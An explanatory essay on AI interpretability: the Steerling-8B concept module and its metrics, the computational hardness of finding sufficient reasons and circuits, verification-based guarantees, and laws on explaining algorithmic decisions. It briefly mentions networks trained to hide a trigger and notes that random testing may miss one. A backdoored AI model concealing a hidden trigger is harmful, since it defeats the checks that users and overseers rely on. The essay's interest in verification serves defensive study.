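Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest training run in the experiment, so it is a demanding test of the second fit. Based on the small diffusion models, this fit predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 10 percent less probability than expected. A straight-line extrapolation had predicted 2.25, which was much too low. The better prediction is impressive, especially since Guide Labs trained the large model on a different mixture of data. But it shows only that the loss of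 a model *with* the module is fairly predictable. Measuring how much the module hurts performance at this size requires a second 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without it, and Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with other developers' models.

Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests. Six other open models of similar size averaged 57.8 percent, ranging from 48.2 for Llama 2 to 67.3 for OLMo 2. After Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions, it scored 33.6 percent on a different set of six tests, while five other models averaged 45.4. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which could account for much of the gap. They also differ in data and design, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. The results do show that a model with a concept module can be useful, although even the newest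 of the other models was well behind the frontier by 2026.

Madsen and colleagues tested how much a stricter design reduces accuracy. They trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and removed the residual so that every prediction had to come from the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a passage, fell from about 36 percent to 31. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance. They kept the residual in their main model, partly because they were unsure how this penalty would compound at larger scale. Their claim of a fixed penalty therefore applies only to a design that lets some of the computation bypass the concepts.

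### Do larger models become easier to understand?

Madsen and colleagues make a second, more surprising claim, that interpretability improves with scale. They measured it in four ways. *Concept loss* is the error in detecting which labelled concepts a passage contains. *Concept independence loss* measures how much the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap. *Concept contribution* is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts rather than the residual. *Concept alignment* is an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of whether the words a concept promotes match its label.

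All four improved with computation in both families that had the module. The researchers then used the small diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, first from computation alone and then from the numbers of parameters and training tokens:

| Measure | Better result | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
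| Concept independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Most of the predictions were close, except those for independence. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling did better than the prediction from computation alone. But it did much worse than the other prediction, even though that formula had fitted the small models better, explaining 94 percent of the variation compared with 75 percent.

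The training run also had a problem that had not appeared in the small experiments. In the last third of the first and longest stage of training, the labelled and unlabelled parts began to overlap much more. Further training reduced the overlap, but in the instruction-following version it rose again, to 2.86, worse than either prediction. Small models are therefore an unreliable guide to at least one of the four measures.

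The measures are narrower than their names suggest. They mostly test whether the module does what Guide Labs trained it to do. They also can't be used on a model without the module, so they don't show that Steerling is easier to understand than an ordinary network. Guide Labs defined the measures itself and has built a product on the model.

Concept contribution is the most misleading, because it counts the unlabelled concepts as explained. Unlabelled concepts outnumber labelled ones three to one, and can make up as many as 128 of the 160 concepts behind each prediction. If the labelled concepts supplied 1 percent of a prediction and the unlabelled ones 87 percent, the score would be 0.88, about the same as Steerling's. Researchers can try to name the unlabelled concepts after training, but that is the same work that sparse autoencoders require.

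The formula also ignores whether contributions cancel out:

$$\text{concept contribution}=\frac{|K|+|U|}{|K|+|U|+|E|}$$

Here K, U and E are the amounts that the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual add to a token's score. Suppose K is 5, U is −5 and E is 1. The labelled and unlabelled concepts cancel out, so the total is 1, all of it from the residual, but the concept contribution is still 10/11, or 0.91.

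The concept loss of 0.002 looks almost perfect because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any passage. If a typical passage contained ten of them, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0027.

Concept alignment is the closest measure of whether a person would understand the labels. The average score of 3.77 falls between "partly" and "mostly" representing the concept. But the scores came from the same language model that wrote the original tags, so it might have rated highly some associations that a person would find odd. Madsen and colleagues did have people check the names in the library, but those people judged words taken from the training text, not the words that Steerling's concepts promote.

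The results support the limited conclusion that larger models learned to use a fixed set of labels more accurately. None of the four measures tests whether someone with access to the concepts can predict Steerling's answers or catch its mistakes, or whether that gets easier in larger models.

### The part that stays opaque

The concept module explains only the final step. For example, it might show that a concept for Texas raised Steerling's score for "Austin", but it can't show how the preceding 32 layers derived Texas from Dallas. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't claim people can understand the whole model.

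The opaque part also grows faster than the readable part. The module makes up about 4 percent of Steerling's parameters, and with the same list of concepts it would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's. Madsen and colleagues present this as good news because the overhead becomes negligible, but the module also covers a smaller share of the network.

The overhead stays low only if the number of concepts stays the same, and a more capable model may need more. Templeton and colleagues found about 12 million active features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, more than 350 times the number of labelled concepts in Steerling. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. In the current design, each labelled concept takes two lists of 4,096 numbers, so all 33,732 take about 276 million parameters. A hundred times as many concepts would take about 28 billion, more than three times the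 size of Steerling itself. The company could compress them, as it did with the unlabelled ones, but when it tested that method, the concepts accounted for less of each prediction.

The missing comparison at Steerling's size would not be very expensive. The main training run used about 161,000 hours of processor time, so at $2 an hour, training the same model without the module would cost around $320,000. Nobody has published a test at frontier scale, which would cost far more. Kimi K3, for example, has about 350 times as many parameters as Steerling.

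## When can an explanation be guaranteed to be correct?

An explanation that passes an experiment on some inputs may still fail on others. A guarantee rules out such failures within stated limits. It specifies which property of the explanation holds, for which inputs, and with what certainty. For example, someone might prove that a short rule gives the same answer as a bank's neural network for every possible applicant, or establish with 99.9 percent confidence that it does so for at least 98 percent of the bank's past applicants. Neither guarantee implies that an applicant will understand the rule.

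Rao's theorems limit how short an explanation can be. Guarantees are limited instead by the time a computer needs to find an explanation or prove it correct, which can be enormous even when the explanation is short.

### Sufficient reasons

Much of the theory is about explaining a single output with a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Suppose three people vote yes, yes and no, and a model returns the majority. The two yes votes are a sufficient reason for the answer "yes", because the third vote can't change it. One yes vote isn't sufficient, since the other two people could both vote no. All three votes are also a sufficient reason, but a less informative one, so researchers look for small sets.

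In symbols, a set of inputs S is a sufficient reason for the model's output on x if

$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every allowed } z$$

The left side takes the inputs in S from x and all the others from z.

A sufficient reason can be correct without being faithful. The bank's network refused applicants from certain postcodes and ignored income. If the guarantee covers every combination of postcode and income, a low income can't be a sufficient reason for refusal. But if it covers only the bank's real customers, and all those who earn under £25,000 live in the refused postcodes, a low income is a sufficient reason, although the network never uses it. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes the general problem. If two inputs always change together, either one is enough to determine the answer, and only the combinations that never occur would show which one matters.

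The obvious way to check a sufficient reason is to try every combination of the other inputs. If a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs and the reason fixes 5 of them, the remaining 25 have 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.5 million. A computer that runs the model a million times a second would finish in 34 seconds. With 100 inputs and 5 fixed, the same computer would need more than a quadrillion years. Finding a reason takes even more work, because there are 142,506 ways to choose 5 of 30 inputs.

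### How hard is it to find one?

Faster methods exist for some models. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the computing time grows as they get larger, using the best possible method on the most difficult cases:

- *Polynomial time* means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the time by no more than a roughly fixed factor. Computer scientists treat these problems as manageable.
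- *NP-complete* problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find, like a large sudoku.
- *coNP-complete* problems are the reverse. One counterexample refutes a claim, but confirming the claim apparently requires ruling out all the possible counterexamples.
- *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems combine the two difficulties. They involve a search for an answer, and even checking a proposed answer means ruling out every counterexample.

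Most computer scientists believe that the last three kinds can't be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies several questions about explanations by their computational complexity. It compares decision trees, multilayer networks, and *perceptrons*, which are networks with no layers between input and output. All the inputs are yes-or-no values.

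| Question about one output | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |

Guaranteed explanations are easy to find for perceptrons because each input affects the score separately. Suppose a perceptron gives an applicant 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a landline, and approves anyone with at least 5. An applicant with all four has 10 points. Her job alone guarantees only 4, but her job and savings together guarantee 7, so those two facts are a smallest sufficient reason. To find such a reason, a program can sort the inputs by how much they help and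 add them in that order until approval is guaranteed.

A program can check a proposed reason for a decision tree's answer by following every branch that fits the input values in that reason and seeing whether they all lead to the same answer. Finding the smallest reason is harder because inputs work in combination. Suppose a tree answers yes if A is true or if B and C are both true, and in this case all three are true. A program that discards inputs one at a time might discard A first and then have to keep both B and C, even though A alone would have been enough. This quick method always finds a reason from which no input can be removed, but it doesn't always find the smallest one.

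Explanations of multilayer networks are even harder to guarantee because these networks can represent any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron can compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x) and "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1). Proving that a network's output never changes can therefore be as hard as proving that an arbitrary formula is never true.

The results fit the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than simple models, but the ranking depends on the question. For example, computing what share of all possible inputs gets a "yes" is easy for decision trees but hard for perceptrons. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and a program can easily check a tree with a million branches that no person could read.

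### Depth and circuits

The questions are already hard for networks with a few layers, so these classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer classification for one question, how many inputs must change before the output does, and showed that it is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result doesn't cover sufficient reasons, and it depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes and a limit on how many digits each weight has. It compares the hardest networks at each depth, so a particular 36-layer network may still be easier to explain than a particular 6-layer one.

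Finding circuits is similarly hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for every input. These problems remain hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

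One weaker goal, finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, is easy. Such a circuit works and contains at least one component it can't do without. A program can list all the components and test only the first half. If that fails, it tests a longer part of the list, and if it works, a shorter one. By repeatedly halving the range, the program finds a point where adding one component turns a failing circuit into a working one. With a million components, this takes about 20 tests, but the resulting circuit could contain hundreds of thousands of components that do nothing useful.

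### Does the worst case matter?

These hardness results describe the most difficult cases, and trained networks may be easier. Barceló and colleagues prove that multilayer networks are hard to explain by translating arbitrary formulas into networks, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks. Modern programs also solve many practical examples of NP-complete problems quickly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses one of these programs to estimate how small a circuit could be.

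Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't prove that anyone will fail to explain a particular network. But Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks avoiding the worst case. A developer usually can't tell in advance whether a network will be easy to explain, and has to run the program and see whether it finishes. I'd be less confident about a network trained to hide a trigger, since someone might have made it difficult to explain on purpose.

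If the usual assumptions are right, the theory rules out a method that quickly finds the smallest sufficient reason for every network. Researchers who want guarantees therefore have to accept a slower method, a larger reason, or a method that works only for some networks.

### Simpler models

One option is to restrict the model. An *additive* model computes a separate function of each input and adds up the results:

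$$f(x)=b+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

In a neural additive model, each gᵢ is a small neural network with one input. A program can therefore find the lowest value of each gᵢ separately, searching one dimension at a time instead of many at once. It can then calculate how much each input would lower the applicant's score if that input took its worst value.

Suppose an applicant's score is 2 points above the threshold, and changes to her four inputs could lower it by at most 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The last three could lower it by 1.9 in total, which isn't enough to change the decision. The first input alone is therefore a sufficient reason for the decision, as long as the inputs can vary independently. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this additive structure to find the smallest sufficient reasons. But according to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), additive models are easier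 to explain only for some kinds of explanation and input.

The restriction can be severe. An ordinary network can compute the distance between two numbers, x and y, with two neurons, but an additive model can't compute it because the effect of raising x depends on y.

An *ensemble*, which combines the answers of several models, isn't always readable, even if it has only a few models and each one is readable. Three decision trees with 100 endings each have at most a million combinations of endings, so a program can check them all, but 100 such trees may have 10²⁰⁰. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that small ensembles of trees are efficiently interpretable, while ensembles of linear models aren't, even when the number of models is fixed.

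A model's structure can also extend a guarantee to inputs that nobody has tested. Simas studied a decision tree that recognises digits from an image divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine the tree's answer on all 510 test images, but 15 were needed to determine it on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. A program could establish this without checking each image, because each leaf of the tree gives one answer for a whole range of block values. If two leaves give different answers but their ranges overlap on every block in a chosen set, that set isn't enough to determine the answer.

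Each number is correct for its own set of inputs. Most of the 4.3 billion images look nothing like digits, so 11 may be more useful to someone who uses the system only on clean handwriting. The safer number is 15 if anyone can send the system any image.

### Smaller regions of input

Another option is to keep an ordinary network but consider only inputs close to a chosen example. The earlier two-neuron network adds max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). If x lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.2, then y − x is always negative, so the second neuron always outputs zero. This proves that the first neuron alone is a correct circuit for this region, since it gives exactly the same answer as the whole network for all of the infinitely many inputs there.

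If x and y can both be anything from 0 to 1, either neuron may be active. A crude program might compute a maximum of 1 for each neuron and therefore 2 for the output, although the output never exceeds 1. A better program would check the cases where x is larger and where y is larger separately. But with n neurons that might be active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. In larger input regions, more neurons can usually be either active or inactive, so proofs get slower or less precise.

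Programs that prove such statements about networks are called *verifiers*. Hadad and colleagues use one to find circuits in image classifiers:

1. They begin with the whole network.
2. They remove one component, by fixing its output at zero for example.
3. They feed the same input to the reduced network and the full one, and ask the verifier whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance.
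4. If the verifier proves that they can't, the component stays out. Otherwise they put it back. Then they try the next component.

The circuit C that remains satisfies

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

where f_G is the full network and δ is the tolerance. The region consists of all the images that differ only slightly from a given batch of examples.

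They compared these circuits with ones found by the usual method, which tests the outputs on sample images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the usual method took about a quarter of a second per circuit, but only 46.5 percent of its circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes. On TaxiNet, the easiest of the four datasets, a proof took three minutes, and only 9.5 percent of the usual method's circuits stayed within the tolerance.

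Zero may be an unrealistic value for a missing component, so Hadad and colleagues also proved that some circuits match the network on the example images for all values of the missing components that can occur somewhere in the region. The proofs took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

A circuit proved correct can still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a network adds up three components whose outputs are x, y and −y. The total is always x, so the last two are unnecessary. But removing only one of them gives a wrong answer, so a program that removes one component at a time would keep all three. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions that prevent this. The circuit must withstand changes to both the inputs and the missing components, and under some further assumptions, adding a component then never breaks a working circuit. The one-at-a-time method then finds a circuit from which nothing more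 can be removed, even in groups, although a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the network.

Verification is the bottleneck. The networks were standard small models from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tries to reduce the work of finding sufficient reasons by building a smaller network whose sufficient reasons also hold for the original. If the search fails, the program gradually enlarges the smaller network. This helps with speed, but the guarantee still applies only to the region the verifier has covered, not to a completely new photograph.

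### Accepting some exceptions

A sufficient reason has to hold without exception, which can force it to include nearly all the inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a more lenient version. For a chosen probability δ, a set S is a *δ-sufficient reason* if

$$\Pr\big(f(z)=f(x)\ \big|\ z_S=x_S\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

where z is a random input from a stated source. If δ is 0.95, at least 95 percent of the inputs that share the fixed values must get the same output.

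Anyone who can run the model can check an explanation approximately by testing it on random inputs. If 69,000 independent tests turn up no exception, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that the explanation fails on fewer than 0.01 percent of inputs from the same source. The number of tests doesn't depend on the network's size, so even the largest models can be checked this way. The guarantee covers only the source of the inputs, which might never include a hidden trigger.

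Allowing exceptions makes an explanation easier to check but can make a good one harder to find. Suppose a lender approves everyone except people with debts and no income, and the four combinations of debts and income are equally common. One approved applicant has both debts and an income. If we fix nothing, 75 percent of people are also approved. If we fix only her debts, 50 percent are. Adding a true fact has made the explanation worse, so a program that discards facts one at a time may stop while unnecessary facts remain. For decision trees, finding a δ-sufficient reason from which no facts can be removed is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The same task is easy if the reason must hold without exception.

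The difficulty disappears when the explanation covers the whole model. A *global* δ-sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output with average probability δ across all cases. In the lending example, the average is 62.5 percent when we fix nothing and 75 percent when we fix debts. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding an input never lowers this average. For a fixed dataset, a program can therefore find a global reason from which no input can be removed in polynomial time, even for a neural network. It runs the network once on each row of data and then only compares rows.

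The guarantee can be uninformative, however. Suppose the set includes exact income, and no two applicants in the data earn the same amount. Each applicant then matches only herself, so income "determines" every decision with probability 1, even if the model ignores it. The guarantee is more useful when many applicants share the same values.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers use to find it. If they look for the circuit that recognises crocodiles, a different but equally good set of crocodile pictures may produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem with random deletion:

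1. They delete each picture with a probability of 60 percent and run an ordinary circuit-finding program on the rest.
2. They repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. They keep a component only if there is strong statistical evidence that it would appear in more than 95 percent of such runs. The confidence for the whole circuit is 99.9 percent.

The guarantee comes from counting the runs that a change could affect. If someone replaces one picture, 60 percent of the runs had deleted it anyway and give the same result as before. A component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95 to 55, so a majority would still include it. In general, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

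$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

where τ is the required share, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. The main guarantee for image networks thus covers one change to a set of 50 pictures.

According to the theorem, the decision to include a component stays the same after the change, but the proof shows only that most runs would still select the component. If the share of runs selecting it had fallen to 55 percent, it would no longer pass the 95 percent threshold and would drop out of the new circuit.

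The guarantee can cover many more changes if the program deletes more examples. For one language task, it covers 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts when the program deletes each prompt with a probability of 99 percent, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

This method is fast because it doesn't need a verifier. Finding a certified circuit in ResNet-101, an image network, took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary run, because the program reuses most of its calculations across the 1,000 runs. Anani and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters.

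But a stable circuit may still be an incorrect explanation of the network. When ResNet-101 used only the certified circuit for each class, it recognised 95 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 78 percent for the full network. On pictures selected to fool image classifiers, the circuits scored 94 percent and the full network 7 percent. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. It may also mean that the circuits don't reproduce what the network does, since a faithful circuit would repeat the network's mistakes. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100 percent.

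### Networks that state their own reasons

A developer could train the network to find sufficient reasons itself, which would avoid a slow search for every output. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a network that produces both an answer and a subset of its inputs. During training, the network runs again with only the selected inputs preserved. Training penalises the network if its answer changes or if it selects too many inputs.

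Training makes sufficient reasons likely but doesn't prove that any particular one is correct. The network might select five words of a review as its reason and give the same answer in every case with those words that training included, yet a different answer in some other case. Someone who needs certainty still has to check each reason, which is coNP-complete in general. But checking a proposed reason takes much less work than searching for one as well, so such networks could be useful alongside a verifier.

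### Proofs built from an explanation

In all these methods, a program writes the proof and nobody needs to understand the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead used an understanding of the network to shorten a proof about its accuracy. They trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list.

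If the list contains four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A proof can be shorter if it uses the explanation that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. Roughly speaking, someone could then check how strongly the numbers in each pair compete for attention, and there are only 4,096 pairs.

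The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so it gives a lower limit, such as "the model is right at least 90 percent of the time". The real accuracy may be higher. The limit also tests the explanation, because if the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof must allow for more possible errors and the limit falls. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave higher limits.

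Such proofs can also help when explanations conflict, as with the two research teams that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned an explanation into a proof. Their networks had learned to combine pairs of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. For 45 percent of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee.

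Proofs are hard to extend to larger networks because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Even when an explanation is essentially right, the weights contain small irregularities that look like noise. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. In a network with 93 layers, such as Kimi K3, they could easily make the guarantee worthless.

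### The wrong guarantee

Some popular explanation methods already come with a mathematical guarantee, but not one that answers most people's questions. SHAP gives each input a score, and the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x)=f(x)-f_{\text{baseline}}$$

This property is called *completeness*. Like the exact split of Steerling's output scores, it guarantees that the parts add up.

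Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone and its average score is 0.6. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.4. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its SHAP value to be −0.2. But many different models have an average of 0.6 and give this applicant 0.4. A small raise would increase her score in some of them and lower it in others. The SHAP value is −0.2 in every case, so she can't use it to tell whether a small raise would help.

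Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also *linear*, which roughly means that adding two models together adds their scores. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method. For models from a fairly flexible class, such as neural networks, these methods may do no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to changes in an input.

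Some of these scores are still useful despite the theorem. If the applicant knows that the model is linear, she can work out which way to change her income from the sign of the score and whether her income is above or below the average. For other models, she can often ask the bank to raise her income slightly in the application and run the model again, which answers her question directly.

### What each guarantee requires

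None of the proofs covers a network close to the size of a leading language model such as Kimi K3, which has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The proofs that a circuit matches its network cover models much smaller than GPT-2 Small. Random testing can be used on networks of any size, but its results aren't certain and don't apply to inputs that the tests don't represent.

| Condition | What it guarantees | Largest model reached | What it gives up |
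|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a simple structure (Simas) | Some inputs determine the answer on every allowed input | A decision tree for digits, with 16 inputs | Free choice of model |
| Small region of inputs (Hadad and colleagues) | A circuit's output stays close to the network's | Small image classifiers | Everything outside the region, and up to 90 minutes per circuit |
| Random tests from a stated source | Exceptions are rare, with a stated confidence | Any model that someone can run often enough | Certainty, and inputs from other sources |
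| Limited changes to the examples (Anani and colleagues) | Most runs still select the circuit's components | GPT-2 Small, about 124 million parameters | Any proof that the circuit matches the network |
| Mechanism already understood (Gross and colleagues) | The model's accuracy is above a stated minimum | Very small transformers | Exact accuracy, and much skilled human work |

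## Do existing laws on explanation rule out opaque models?

None of the main laws on explanation bans a model just because nobody can explain it. France's Constitutional Council and the EU's highest court have come closest, by limiting how public authorities use algorithms that change their own rules. Lenders in the United States and Europe can generally use a network they don't understand, provided they can determine accurately enough why it rejected an applicant. None of these laws requires mathematical proof that the reasons are right.

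### What a law can demand

Suppose the bank whose network refuses applicants from certain postcodes and ignores income uses a large network that reads 20 facts about each person. Nobody at the bank knows how it works. The network refuses a woman who earns £22,000, and no employee looks at her case. A law could oblige the bank to do any of three things:

- *Document how it built and tested the system.* Good records are enough for this, so the duty can't rule out an opaque model.
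- *Give reasons for the decision.* This rules out a model only if nobody can find reasons that meet the legal standard.
- *Understand the system.* If "understand" means knowing how the network computes its scores, this rules out every opaque model. If it means knowing what the network is for and how often it's wrong, it rules out hardly any.

The bank can offer her two post-hoc explanations. One is the rule "refuse anyone earning under £25,000", which agrees with the network in 97 percent of cases. The other comes from rerunning the network with one fact changed at a time, trying ten values for each of the 20 facts, or 200 runs in all. These runs show that a different postcode would have changed the decision but a higher income wouldn't have. Under most of these laws, whether the bank complies depends on which explanation it sends.

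### France's limit on self-revising algorithms

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm can change its own rules, so officials wouldn't know which rules had produced a decision.

The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but required officials to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it handled their case. It concluded that an authority can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

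The ban on self-revision does not rule out opaque models. Most networks stop changing when training ends, so they don't revise themselves. An authority that retrains its network every month also seems to comply if an official approves each version before use. The ban would, however, make it illegal to use a simple table of points that adjusts itself every night without approval, even though anyone can read the points.

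The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle for an opaque network. Suppose a French public agency uses the bank's network to refuse state-backed loans. Officials rerun it and learn that an applicant's postcode was decisive. They could argue that this explains how the network handled her case. She could reply that it shows which fact mattered but not how the network used it, and that explaining "in detail" requires more. The Council also assumed that the authority defines the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance, which nobody does when training sets the weights. If a court accepted her argument, no French authority could let an opaque network decide alone, which is the closest any of these laws would come to a general ban.

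But the decision applies only to public authorities, so it doesn't affect a private bank. It also covers only decisions that rest entirely on an algorithm, so the agency could keep its network by having an official make each decision and treat the score as one consideration.

The Council was clearer about secrecy. Officials must tell people the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If they can't describe how it works without revealing a protected secret, they can't use it as the sole basis for a decision. Officials can therefore be barred from relying solely on a secret formula with three terms, while it remains arguable whether they may rely solely on a published network that nobody understands.

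### Air passengers and self-learning systems

Under a 2016 EU directive, national authorities compare air passengers' booking details with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out suspects the police don't yet know about. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this screening in 2022, in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*.

*Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, by Biltgen (2024), one of the Court's judges, summarises the ruling. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it "impossible to understand the reason why a given program arrived at a positive match". A passenger who can't learn the reason may have no effective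 way to challenge the match in court.

Passengers have good reason to want an explanation. About five in six of the people whom automated screening flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court therefore required an officer to review every match individually, and to give the result of that review precedence over the program's. An officer who doesn't know why the program flagged someone has much less to check.

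Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling excludes. Rotenberg (2022) describes it as a red line for machine learning techniques, which would cover nearly all neural networks. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, calls the passage "rather ambiguous". On its reading, authorities may still use machine learning to set the criteria, but only under very strict conditions.

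The wording favours the narrower reading, that the Court excluded only systems that change without human intervention or review. It would not have needed to specify such systems if it had wanted to exclude all machine learning. A frozen network doesn't fit that description, but the Court's worry about opacity applies to it just as much as to a network that keeps learning.

Other parts of the ruling address that worry more directly by requiring authorities to make sure that passengers can understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge and in principle the passenger must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. A frozen network might pass the test for self-learning but still fail these requirements.

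The ruling interprets a directive on passenger data, so it doesn't apply to the bank's loan. But its reasoning about remedies could affect other decisions by public authorities. Another article in Verfassungsblog (2023) raises this reasoning in connection with European visa decisions, after the Dutch data protection authority questioned the use of profiling in them. Extending it to those decisions would take another judgment, and the Court could limit the reasoning to screening on the scale used for passengers.

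### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders have a much older duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to entitle people to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

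The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders can't use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. The Bureau also rejected the excuse that a lender doesn't understand its own methods. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

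The circular is no longer in force because the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gave general reasons for it, including a policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It complained that many of the documents went beyond the law and criticised one about fees in particular, but it raised no specific objection to the circular on algorithms. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, suggests that the Bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents, which isn't quite right given these complaints.

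The withdrawal didn't change the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. None of them affects the duty to give reasons. The circular's conclusion also follows from the duty, even without guidance. If a lender must give accurate reasons for every refusal, it breaks the law whenever it refuses someone using a model for which it can't give them.

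Enforcement has become less likely, since the Bureau said it was cutting its own enforcement back to what statutes require. But other federal regulators also enforce the law, and refused applicants can sue.

### Which reasons count as accurate?

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank's income rule fails this requirement. Even if the rule matches past decisions well, the network didn't refuse the woman because of her income, so an American lender that told her it did would be giving a false reason.

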